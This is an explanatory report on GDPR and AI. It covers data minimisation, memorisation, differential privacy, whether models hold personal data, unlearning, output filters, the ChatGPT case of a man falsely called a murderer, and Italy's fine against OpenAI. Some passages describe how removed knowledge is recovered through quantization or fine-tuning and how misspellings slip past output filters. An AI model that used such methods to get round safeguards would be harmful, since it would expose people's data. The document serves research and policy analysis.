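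One-click refusal addresses the most reliable finding in the experiments, that hiding the refuse button raises consent rates by 20 percentage points or more. Fewer banners might also lead people to pay more attention to those that remain, though nobody has tested this. But anyone who refuses would have to do so on every website that tracks its visitors, three times a year, and would still depend on each site to respect the answer.

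Neither version would cover AI training itself. The cookie rule concerns storing and reading information on someone's device, so a company would not need cookie consent to train on posts or chats already on its own servers. The Council's changes would also take time to reach users, since member states would have 24 months after the law enters into force to write them into national law.

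## Whether collecting less data protects people, and what it costs in accuracy

Companies must comply with data minimisation even if nobody reads their privacy notices or clicks their consent buttons, so the rule can protect people whom consent does not. But the GDPR sets no fixed limit on how much data a company may collect. Computer scientists have tried to define the rule in a way regulators could measure, and have tested whether smaller datasets protect the people in them.

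### Measuring what is necessary

Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, define minimisation as a search for the smallest dataset that still does the job. Picture the data as a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them, such as age or income. For every cell, the researchers decide whether to keep it or blank it out. They want to keep as few cells as possible, subject to one condition:

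error of the model trained on the reduced table − error of the model trained on the full table ≤ α

Here α is the loss of accuracy they will tolerate. They measure both errors on the full table, so a model cannot score well just because the difficult cases were removed.

A company can hold less data by including fewer people or by keeping fewer facts about each. *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) calls these horizontal and vertical minimisation, respectively. A hospital that wants to predict a disease could use 10,000 patients' records instead of 100,000, or it could drop everyone's address and replace exact ages with ranges. If it uses fewer patients, someone who steals the data will find nothing about those left out, but the rest are as exposed as before. Dropping facts gives everyone some protection, though how much depends on whether the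 missing facts can be inferred from those that remain.

Suppose a model's error is 0.10 + 1/√n, where n is the number of records. More data cannot bring the error below 0.10. The error is 0.11 with 10,000 records, about 0.103 with 100,000, and 0.101 with a million, so the last 900,000 records lower it by about 0.2 percentage points.

Whether those 900,000 records are "necessary" depends on what the company is trying to achieve. If it needs an error of at most 0.105, 40,000 records are enough. If it accepts an error 0.001 higher than it gets with a million records, it needs 250,000. If its purpose is the lowest possible error, it needs the full million, and could justify collecting the next million too. Over a million decisions, the extra 900,000 records prevent roughly 2,200 mistakes. That might be a good reason to collect them for a cancer screening test, but it is a poor one for recommending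 films.

EU case law does not settle how much accuracy a company must give up. The test from the Dutch tennis case is whether less intrusive means would be just as effective. Read literally, it favours whoever collects the most, since 100,000 records are never quite as effective as a million. Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) take a stricter view in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*. If a company can get similarly robust results with less personal data, they consider the extra data probably unnecessary. They also regard "improving user experience" as too vague to be a lawful purpose, and propose tying the purpose to a measured level of performance. Under the GDPR, the company is the first to choose that level.

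### Experiments on recommendation systems

Biega and colleagues tested their approach on film ratings, which are personal data because researchers have identified people by linking private rating collections with public ones. The team took about 2,500 users of the film site MovieLens, each with at least 45 ratings. They gave the system the full records of 70% of these users and only a few ratings from each of the rest. The team then measured how far the system's predictions for the second group were from ratings those people had actually given.

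The researchers tried two algorithms. One finds the 30 users with the most similar taste, while the other, matrix factorisation, summarises each person's taste in 30 numbers. The table gives the typical error in stars, on a scale from half a star to five, when the researchers chose the visible ratings at random.

| Ratings visible per person | Share withheld | Error, similar users | Error, matrix factorisation |
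|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.062 | 0.876 |
| 3 | 96% | 1.051 | 0.861 |
| 7 | 90% | 1.013 | 0.843 |
| 15 | 79% | 0.963 | 0.828 |
| All | None | 0.915 | 0.818 |

With 15 ratings per person, the error of matrix factorisation was only about 1% higher than with all their ratings. Its ranking of films hardly changed even with one rating per person. When it was given only the films people liked best, more ratings made its predictions worse, and its error rose from 0.886 with one rating to 0.999 with 15.

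These reductions were possible because the algorithms had learned from the complete records of 70% of the users. The experiment therefore shows that a service can manage with little data about one person if it already has a great deal about many others.

The averages also hid large losses for some individuals. Biega and colleagues therefore distinguish global minimisation, which keeps average quality within the tolerance, from per-user minimisation, which keeps each person's quality within it. A company that must meet the per-user standard can remove much less data and would struggle to predict who will lose out. For the similar-users algorithm, traits such as the number and variety of a person's ratings explained at most about 10% of the differences in loss. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025), a later study of recommendation systems, argues that the necessary amount differs from user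 to user, so a uniform cap may not be the best way to follow the law.

A company that is still collecting data does not know how much more would help. Shanmugam, Shabanian and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws*, designed a procedure for deciding when to stop. It relies on the fact that accuracy usually improves in three phases. At first the model has too little data to be useful, then each batch brings a clear improvement, and finally more data adds little. The researchers argue that a company could hardly justify further collection of personal data as necessary in this last phase.

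Their procedure collects a small batch, estimates the curve from the data so far, and stops when the expected improvement per additional record falls below a threshold. With the formula above, a threshold of 0.0000005 would end collection at 10,000 records, and a threshold ten times lower would end it at about 46,000. As with α, someone has to choose the threshold, because the mathematics does not determine it.

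The researchers tested the procedure on film ratings and on Google reviews of local businesses. On the larger set of reviews, with a threshold of 0.0000002, it collected 41% of the available ratings, while an ideal rule based on the whole curve would have collected 42%. The simple curve that engineers usually fit would have led to collecting 62%, because it doesn't account for the flattening and so overestimates the gain from more data. The right share varied widely between datasets, with the same threshold stopping collection at about a quarter of the larger film dataset and about two thirds of a smaller one.

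About 20% of users got worse predictions as the system collected more data, though part of this may be noise, since the researchers had few ratings to check each person's predictions against. Methods that asked only for the most informative ratings needed less data overall but took most of it from a small group of users. The researchers also warn that a company acting in bad faith could choose a type of model that needs a lot of personal data, then truthfully show a regulator that it needs the data.

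### Whether smaller datasets resist privacy attacks

Even a much smaller dataset can expose the people in it. Ganesh and colleagues tested this on several datasets, including one with financial information on 11,162 customers from a bank's telemarketing campaign. They could reduce the training data to 18.75% of its original size with a 2% drop in accuracy, and to 6.25% with a 5% drop.

The researchers then assumed that the reduced table had leaked and measured two risks. Re-identification risk is how easily someone who already had information about a customer could find that customer's row, and reconstruction risk is how closely someone could estimate the blanked-out cells. Neither risk fell in proportion to the size of the table. On a collection of scanned handwritten digits, re-identification risk stayed close to its maximum for most methods after they had removed about 80% of the data,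 because the remaining pixels still formed distinctive patterns. Reconstruction risk stayed significant even in the smallest tables, because facts about people tend to be correlated and anyone who knows the general pattern can fill in many of the gaps.

Removing whole rows at random reduced re-identification risk, because nobody can find a person who is not in the table. Keeping only the most useful columns, a standard technique in machine learning, helped little, because a column that is useful for prediction may also single people out. The law does not distinguish between the two methods, and a company that reports removing 80% of its data has told the regulator little about the remaining risk.

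The remedy is to make privacy part of the goal when choosing which data to remove. When Ganesh and colleagues gave priority to removing columns with many different values, such as phone numbers, they more than halved the re-identification risk for the digits dataset with the same loss of accuracy. The adjustment also helped with the bank data, but not with a dataset about employment. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) applies the same idea to systems that detect unusual events in video. For each way of reducing the footage, it measures how well detection still works and how much private information another model can infer.

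The same method was run on the bank data five times, removing 75% of the cells each time, and no two of the resulting tables overlapped by more than about 26%. Many different small datasets can therefore serve the same purpose, and hardly any single cell is indispensable. This bears on the open question of whether developers must justify each web page or only the whole collection. If judges looked at records one at a time, they would find nearly every one unnecessary, even though the developer could not remove them all. A regulator would do better to judge the size and make-up of the whole collection, as the EDPB does when it asks developers to narrow their criteria.

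Other ways of holding less data can also fail to protect people. The EDPB suggests replacing real records with synthetic ones, but Staab and colleagues point out that the program that generates them can memorise the originals, especially when it has few to learn from. In federated learning, users' devices train a shared model and send the company only their changes to it, so the company never holds the raw data. But a company that wants to see the data can extract complete examples from those changes.

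### What language models memorise

Training sets for language models fit this framework badly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to developers collecting text for purposes that nobody specified when people wrote it, and collecting more than any single purpose requires. The risk also differs from that of a stolen database table, because few outsiders ever see the training data, but anyone can prompt the finished model, which may reproduce passages from that data.

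Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that larger models memorise more, and that models memorise a passage better if it occurs many times in the training data. They also found that a model is more likely to continue a passage word for word when prompted with a longer stretch of it, so tests with short prompts will miss some of what the model has memorised.

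Repetition in the training data is the easiest thing for developers to reduce. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that models trained on text without duplicates produced memorised passages about ten times less often, with no loss of accuracy. Removing duplicates is one of the few forms of minimisation with no obvious drawback. But it does not address passages that occur only once, and it may miss facts about a person that are repeated in differently worded articles.

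Other cuts can make privacy worse. If a developer halves its dataset but trains for as long as before, the model sees each remaining passage twice as often. Staab and colleagues note that this raises the risk that the model memorises data about the people still in the dataset. They see a similar tension in more powerful models, which may need less data about a user to answer well but can leak more of their training data. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) advises developers of models trained on medical data to choose the sizes of the model and dataset together and to reduce how often the model sees the same data. It also advises them to test the finished model for leaks, because removing names from the records beforehand is not enough.

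### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single record has much influence on the result. Take two training sets that differ in only one record. For every possible outcome of training, the guarantee requires that:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without the record + δ

The same must hold the other way round. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. If we ignore δ, someone who starts out thinking a passage is as likely as not to be in the training data can become at most about 88% sure by studying the model.

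Developers usually get this guarantee by changing how the model learns. For each training example, the computer works out how to adjust the model to predict that example better. The developer caps the size of each adjustment, adds up the adjustments from a large batch, and mixes in random noise before changing the model. A pattern that thousands of examples share survives the noise, but a detail found in only one example tends to disappear.

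*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start, with an ε of at most 2. The model has a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from the same collection of 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as Google's earlier Gemma 2 models. The researchers tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and checking whether it produced the next 50. They detected none, even when they allowed small differences, but they did detect memorisation in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy.

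The table compares VaultGemma with an ordinary Google model of the same size and with OpenAI's GPT-2 XL from 2019, which is slightly larger. Google's researchers ran the first three tests. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), in which each model wrote encyclopaedia articles and another model counted how many of their claims the real Wikipedia articles supported.

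| Test (% correct or supported) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |
| Claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |

Google's researchers estimate that private training today produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. The loss is greatest on trivia, which is consistent with how the noise added in training works, since answering a trivia question often requires a fact that few documents mention.

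Ramesh and colleagues examined this by teaching the older model GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared only once in each of 15 rounds of training. With enough noise to bring ε to 13 or below, it learned none of the invented facts, even those that appeared 60 times per round, or 900 times in total.

The developer wants this result to some extent, because a fact that appears only once or twice on the web may well concern a private person. But when the models had failed to learn a fact, they wrote something false instead of leaving it out. This replaces one problem under the GDPR with another, because the regulation requires personal data to be accurate.

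Accuracy falls less if a developer applies differential privacy only when fine-tuning an existing model. Ramesh and colleagues did this with GPT-J, an open model from 2021, and the share of supported claims in its science articles fell from 56.1% to 53.6%. This protects only the new data, so the model may still reproduce whatever it memorised earlier.

In *LLM-CEG* (2026), three models fine-tuned with differential privacy revealed less about their training data than an ordinary model and predicted general text better. A test of whether particular records had been part of the fine-tuning data scored 0.358 on the ordinary model, where 0 means no better than guessing, and at most 0.10 on the private models. This may not mean that privacy can be had without a loss of quality. The ordinary model had memorised its training data almost completely, so the noise added for privacy may simply have corrected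 a badly trained model. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private models often predicted text better than ordinary ones while making more false claims, so this measure of quality misses the main drawback of private training.

VaultGemma's guarantee is also limited because it applies to each stretch of 1,024 tokens rather than to each person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For a passage with seven copies, the factor of 7.4 grows to about 1.2 million, which is effectively no limit. The guarantee weakens in the same way for anyone whose details appear on many pages. The memorisation test still found nothing, but it looked for passages that the model repeated almost word for word, so it would have missed a fact in new wording.

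Differential privacy does not reduce collection either. Google's developers still had to gather and store the 13 trillion tokens. According to Staab and colleagues, a developer needs more data to reach a given accuracy with differential privacy than without it. The technique protects people from those who use the model, but not from the developer or from someone who breaks into the developer's servers.

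*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) raises the opposite objection, that differential privacy protects too much. Differential privacy guards against someone who has the model itself, but most chatbot users see only its answers, so developers lose accuracy to prevent an attack that most people cannot carry out. This is a fair point about models that companies run on their own servers, but it does not apply to models that anyone can download, such as VaultGemma or Meta's open ones.

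### People whose data nobody collected

Before writing the review, Staab had worked on a different risk, that language models can infer personal details from what people write. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), he and three colleagues gave language models Reddit comments and asked for the writer's location, income, sex and similar details. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The writers need not have stated these details, since a passing remark about a local traffic rule can be enough to place someone in a particular city.

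Viljoen's objection to consent, that other people's data can expose someone who refuses, therefore applies to minimisation too. A developer could have excluded everything these users posted and still built a model that could guess where they live.

Differential privacy does not prevent this kind of inference either. It ensures that a model comes out nearly the same whether or not a given person's record was in the training data, so a model that can predict someone's illness from her shopping could have done so without her record.

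People are bad at protecting themselves against this kind of guess. Zhou and colleagues, in work on prompts, cite user studies in which people underestimated what a model could infer and often tried to hide it by rephrasing, without success. Ramesh and colleagues cite three studies from 2024 for the view that simple anonymisation, such as removing names, gives insufficient protection.

Minimisation is still of some use. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, a study of the directive that preceded the GDPR, argues that enforcing minimisation would leave companies with less data for building predictive models, including models that infer confidential facts about people outside the data. Minimisation helps when a company has to learn a pattern from its own customers, as an online shop does if it wants to recognise pregnancy from purchases. But a general-purpose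 language model has already learned many patterns from public text, so anyone who uses it needs only a sample of a person's writing to make inferences about them. The law can then intervene only when somebody uses the model on that person.

### Testing for discrimination

A company that does not keep sensitive data also cannot check whether its system discriminates. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans and, to minimise data, does not record applicants' ethnic origin. The system can still treat ethnic groups differently, because addresses and job histories may reveal much the same information, but the bank cannot compare its decisions across those groups.

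Using average error to decide how much data to remove adds to the danger. If a group makes up a tenth of the bank's customers, its error can rise by 20 percentage points while the overall error rises by only two. Ganesh and colleagues add that minimisation tends to remove records that resemble the majority, because these are the most redundant, so people from minorities are more likely to remain in the data and bear the privacy risk.

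The GDPR requires data to be "adequate" as well as limited. Biega and colleagues read this as sometimes requiring a company to process more data about under-represented groups, so that its results are accurate for them too. But this reading does not lift the separate ban on processing special category data, such as ethnic origin.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created an exception that allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special category data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, providers had to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and delete the special category data once they had corrected the bias.

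In 2026 the EU widened this exception through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a separate law from the proposal to amend the GDPR. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks legislation. The exception now also covers other providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems). A bank that buys its loan software from someone else can therefore use the exception to run its own tests on the software.

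The AI Act's exception permits a bank to use data on ethnic origin to test for bias, but a bank that has never collected this data must either ask its customers, some of whom will refuse, or estimate it from names and addresses. Estimating creates a new sensitive record, possibly a wrong one, about people who never chose to disclose their ethnic origin.

Still, the bank needs far less data to test a model than to train one. If the true error rate for a group is around 10%, a random sample of about 900 of its members is enough to measure it to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. The bank could ask a few thousand customers and keep their answers separate from the system that decides on loans. It may need more data to correct a bias than to find one, particularly if the model performs badly for a group because the training data included too few of its members.

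## Whether personal data can be removed from a trained model

A person who withdraws consent, or objects successfully, can have her posts deleted from a developer's training files. By then the developer may have trained a model on them. If the model contains no personal data, her rights cover only the files, and the developer can keep using and selling the model. If the model does contain her data, the developer needs a legal ground for keeping it, and so does any company that downloads a copy.

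### Hamburg's argument that models store nothing personal

Hamburg's data protection authority took the first view in its discussion paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024). The argument starts with tokens, the pieces into which a language model splits text. A typical program splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop, and turns each token into a number. Training then adjusts billions of parameters until the model predicts well which token comes next. The name Mia Müller is not stored anywhere in the model. The model has learned that "Mü" is often followed by "ller", and in other contexts by "he", which makes "Mühe", the German word for effort.

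The authority compared the word fragments and statistical links in a model with things the CJEU has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something that belongs to one, but in the authority's view the fragments and links do not. The authority also rejected a comparison with encryption, because no key turns the parameters back into the training text.

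The Hamburg data protection authority doubted that memorisation proves a model contains personal data, since output that matches the training data may be a coincidence. It added that under CJEU case law, data are personal only if someone could identify the person by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. An attacker needs expertise and must compare the output with training data that developers rarely publish. Deliberately getting round a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

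If the Hamburg data protection authority is right, people can demand access, correction or deletion for personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not in the model itself. Storing a language model on a company's own server would create no duties under the GDPR.

### What the parameters hold

The Hamburg data protection authority correctly describes how language models store text, but its conclusion that they contain no personal data goes too far. A fragment such as "Mü" means nothing on its own, but neither does a single letter in a medical record, because the information lies in the order. A model's parameters also hold information about order, over stretches long enough to link a full name to a town and an illness. Unlike the link between "Mü" and "ller", which comes from countless texts about many people, the link between a name and an illness may come from one forum thread.

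Coincidence is a poor explanation when a model reproduces a long passage, such as the 50-token continuations that Google looked for when it tested VaultGemma. If a model that had never seen such a passage had an even chance of guessing each token, it would get all 50 right about once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, or once in a quadrillion. Stock phrases are easier to guess, and short facts are much easier. A random guess at a stranger's birthday, for example, is right about once in 365 tries.

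The size of the models gives Hamburg a better argument. VaultGemma was trained on 13,000 tokens per parameter, so it could not hold most of its training text. A model like this can retain only some passages and facts, mostly those that appeared often in its training data, and the developer has no list of the people they are about.

### The EDPB's answer

In its Opinion 28/2024, five months after Hamburg's paper, the EDPB rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The Board said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and that encoding them mathematically does not make them anonymous if someone can extract them. It told national authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

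A model is anonymous only if, for every person whose data were used to train it, it is very unlikely that somebody will extract that person's data directly from the model or that a query will return them, whether or not the user was looking for them. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person to imitate their voice.

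The developer has to supply the evidence. An authority will look at how it chose and filtered its sources, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how it tested the model. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. A model that only a company's employees can access may need less testing than one that anybody can download. If the documents do not convince the authority, it can find that the developer has breached the accountability principle.

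Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI) also disagrees with Hamburg. The BfDI (2025) stated, when announcing a consultation on AI models in July 2025, that large language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

### EDPS v SRB and the draft on anonymisation

Under the CJEU's 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), whether coded records count as personal data can depend on who holds them. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the shareholders and creditors that it would. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) found that the SRB had breached its duty to inform them.

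The SRB argued that the duty to inform did not apply if the comments were anonymous to Deloitte. The Court rejected this because the duty arises when an organisation collects the data, and at that moment the SRB knew who had written the comments. The SRB therefore had to name Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify the writers.

The ruling suggests that an AI model can be personal data for one company and not for another. A developer that still has the training files can check which outputs are real, while a hospital that runs the same model on a closed system may be unable to. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (7 July 2026) limits this reasoning. If a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people in them, the data count as personal for both. A developer that publishes a model for download would therefore have to consider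 whether anyone who might download it could identify people from it.

Companies that process data on a controller's instructions must also adopt the controller's perspective. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) calls this striking, because Deloitte was such a company and the Court could not take that into account.

The draft sets three criteria. Data that meet all of them are anonymous, and data that fail one need closer analysis:

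- No Record Isolation: the data contain no unique combination of characteristics that belongs to one person.
- No Linkage: nobody can match a record to one about the same person in another dataset.
- No Inference: nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person from the data.

The inference criterion matters most for language models, which contain no separate records. The EDPB considers a user who prompts a model with a few details about someone to obtain new ones. To tell whether the answer comes from that person's data, it proposes comparing the model with one trained on the same data without anything about the person. If both models support the same conclusion, the conclusion rests on knowledge about people in general, but if only the original model does, that model relates to the person.

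Suppose OpenAI had trained a model on the chat about Karim, the teacher in Lyon with multiple sclerosis. A model that had never seen the chat might still give the right diagnosis to somebody who described his symptoms, but not to somebody who typed only his name and school. A correct answer to the second prompt would therefore show that the trained model held his data. No developer could train a second large model for every person who asks, and the EDPB allows a controller to show instead that general knowledge would have been enough to reach the conclusion.

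The draft weakens Hamburg's argument about disproportionate effort. The EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster. The EDPB generally assumes that people obey the law, unless there is evidence that they ignore a particular prohibition. Data can also stop being anonymous as techniques improve, and whoever holds the data then becomes accountable for it.

One of the EDPB's examples supports Hamburg's position, however. Someone works out the salaries of a large organisation's staff and confidently gets one right, but cannot tell whose it is. The EDPB does not regard this as identifying anyone. Users of a chatbot that mixes memorised facts with invented ones can be in much the same position, unless they can check the answer elsewhere. But the EDPB's 2024 opinion counted even inaccurate personal data, inferred statistically, as something a person might extract from a model.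 The final guidelines should say which view applies to chatbots.

A general-purpose model would struggle to qualify as anonymous under the EDPB's draft. When anonymisation works for most people in a dataset but not all, the EDPB wants the whole dataset treated as personal data unless the holder handles the parts separately. Nobody can yet separate one person's data from the rest of a model, so the whole model could fall under the GDPR if even a few people's data can be reliably extracted. The consultation on the draft closed on 30 October 2026.

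### When a developer trained the model unlawfully

The classification also affects what happens if a developer had no legal basis for the training. An authority can fine the developer, restrict the processing, or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided this is proportionate. The EDPB tells authorities to consider the harm to people, the volume of data, and what is technically and financially feasible, including whether the developer could retrain the model instead.

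In the first case, the model retains personal data and the developer itself keeps using it. The developer's earlier breach does not automatically make the later use unlawful. But if the developer relies on legitimate interest, the breach counts in the balancing test, because people may not expect the use and may face greater risks from it.

In the second case, the model retains personal data and another company uses the model. That company must appropriately check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. It should ask where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The riskier the use, the more thorough the check must be. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems have to declare that their systems comply with data protection law, but this declaration is not conclusive.

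In the third case, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not affect its later use. The GDPR still applies to any personal data that users type in.

Hamburg would place every language model in the third scenario, so only the developer would answer for unlawful training. The EDPB's approach gives buyers a reason to ask how a model was trained, though few could verify the answers. It could also let a developer that trained a model unlawfully keep the benefit by proving that the model is anonymous, although the authority could still punish the training and might order the developer to delete the model. National law can be stricter. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

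### Retraining

If a model holds someone's data, the most thorough remedy is to delete that person's records from the training set and retrain from scratch, so that the new model does not depend on them. This works only if the developer finds every copy, including articles and posts that other people wrote about the person. Even then, the new model may infer facts about the person from general patterns.

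Retraining a large model from scratch for each deletion request is far too expensive. In practice, a developer can leave the person's data out when it trains its next model, and the person waits until that model replaces the old one.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning tries to remove data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. In a common version, the developer trains the model further on the material to be forgotten, but rewards bad predictions instead of good ones, while also training it on other text to preserve its remaining abilities. For large language models, these methods come with no proof that the information is gone. The developer stops when the model fails a set of questions about the material, but other questions may still bring it out.

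Researchers have repeatedly recovered "unlearned" material from models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), did so just by storing the parameters less precisely, which people often do to run a model on a smaller computer. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve a model's other abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge, and 83% after the researchers rounded each parameter to one of 16 values. Such methods change the parameters only slightly, to protect those other abilities, so rounding can erase the change. For example, if unlearning moves a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54 and the rounding allows only steps of 0.1, both values become 0.5.

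A little further training can have the same effect. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested models from which developers had tried to remove knowledge useful for biological weapons. The researchers could undo the best unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

Leaving material out of the training data lasts much better than trying to remove it afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts about dangerous biology out of the training data for *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The resulting models resisted relearning the material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts. This supports the EDPB's preference for filtering before training, although a program can recognise a paper on viruses more easily than it can find every passage about a private person.

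Attacks that round a model's weights or retrain it require a copy of the model, so they threaten models that anyone can download more than those a company keeps on its own servers. For a hosted chatbot, unlearning may well be enough to stop ordinary users from seeing a fact. It is much weaker evidence that the model no longer holds the fact, and the EDPB wants authorities to consider direct access to the model too. The EDPB lists techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among possible safeguards, but its draft on scraping concedes that nobody can easily delete such data after training.

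### Output filters

An output filter is a separate program that checks the question or the answer and blocks it if, for example, it contains a certain name. The model itself is unchanged. A developer can install a filter within hours, and it reliably stops the exact cases it covers. But a user who misspells the name, or asks which teacher on a certain street is ill, may get past it. The filter may also block harmless answers about other people with the same name, and the developer has to keep the name on a list to block it.

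In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB accepted that filters make personal data less likely to appear in a model's answers, but noted that they may offer no protection against someone with direct access to the model. Filters alone therefore cannot make a model anonymous.

### The Norwegian man whom ChatGPT called a murderer

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. The crimes and the sentence were invented, and nobody had ever accused him of a crime. But the answer correctly gave his hometown, Trondheim, and the number of his sons, and the age gap between them was close to the real one.

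On 20 March 2025, noyb (2025) filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority on behalf of a man who, according to the complaint, had complained to the company himself and received a standard reply. The group argued that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's accuracy principle. It asked the authority to make the company delete the disputed output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about him, to restrict the use of his data during the investigation, and to consider a fine.

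In April 2024, noyb complained about a public figure's wrong date of birth. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it for certain prompts. noyb objects that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as to data it shows to users.

Holmen's case is harder to fix than a wrong date because there may be nothing to erase. The model probably assembled the story from patterns in crime reports, not from a document that called him a murderer. Fine-tuning it to describe him correctly would mean teaching it more about a man who is not a public figure. Training it to decline questions about him would require less of his data, but would work much like a filter.

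The true details are more troubling because they might show that the model had retained something about his family. They might also be lucky guesses, since Trondheim is a large city and a plausible home for someone with a Norwegian name. The EDPB's comparison of models trained with and without his data would answer this, but only OpenAI could carry it out. The complaint does not depend on the result, because even Hamburg's data protection authority accepts that a chatbot's answer about a named person is personal data, which that person can have corrected.

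The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports OpenAI's statement that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since updated its models. ChatGPT now searches the web when someone asks who a person is, and noyb confirms that it no longer calls the man a murderer. The search gives the model better material to answer from, but does not correct what its parameters may hold. The group also points out that the false story could have entered later training data through his own conversation with ChatGPT. noyb argues that he cannot be sure the story is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

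No authority has yet decided whether OpenAI must do any of this. noyb had argued that the American company, not its small Dublin office, controlled the model, which would have let the Norwegian authority handle the case itself. By the end of June 2025, the Irish Data Protection Commission had taken over as lead authority. noyb still listed the complaint as pending 20 months after filing it.

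## Whether the rules are enforced against AI companies

The Norwegian man's complaint went to Ireland because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. The authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads every cross-border case against it. Google, Meta, TikTok and X all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish DPC leads most of the large cases. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, and each national authority may act against it alone. OpenAI had no EU establishment when Italy began investigating it, but set one up during the investigation, and Italy lost its case as a result.

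### Italy's block on ChatGPT and the €15 million fine

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without an office in the EU. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew the service there. In April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI made a list of changes. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, according to Digital Policy Alert.

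OpenAI responded to the ban within weeks by publishing a privacy notice, offering an opt-out from training and introducing an age check, as the law professor Theodore Christakis recounts in the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

The Garante went on investigating, and on 2 November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million on five grounds:

- OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the fault in March 2023.
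- It could not show that it had identified a legal ground for training its models before it began.
- Its privacy policy did not inform people properly.
- It had no system for checking users' ages.
- It had not run an information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023.

The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

The Garante faulted OpenAI for starting training before it had settled on a legal ground, which is a breach of the accountability principle. That finding was narrower than many headlines suggested. A developer that writes a careful legitimate interest assessment before scraping would avoid it, so even if the fine had been upheld, it would have left open the larger question of whether scraping is lawful.

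### Why the Court of Rome annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 the court suspended the fine, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 a single judge annulled the whole decision, and the reasons became public in May.

The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026) depends on the timing of events. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised it as the company's establishment in the EU. The Garante had formally opened its proceedings three weeks before that recognition and decided the case nine months after it. The GDPR does not specify what happens to a pending case when a company acquires an establishment, but under a 2019 EDPB opinion the case passes to the new lead authority unless another authority has already taken a final decision.

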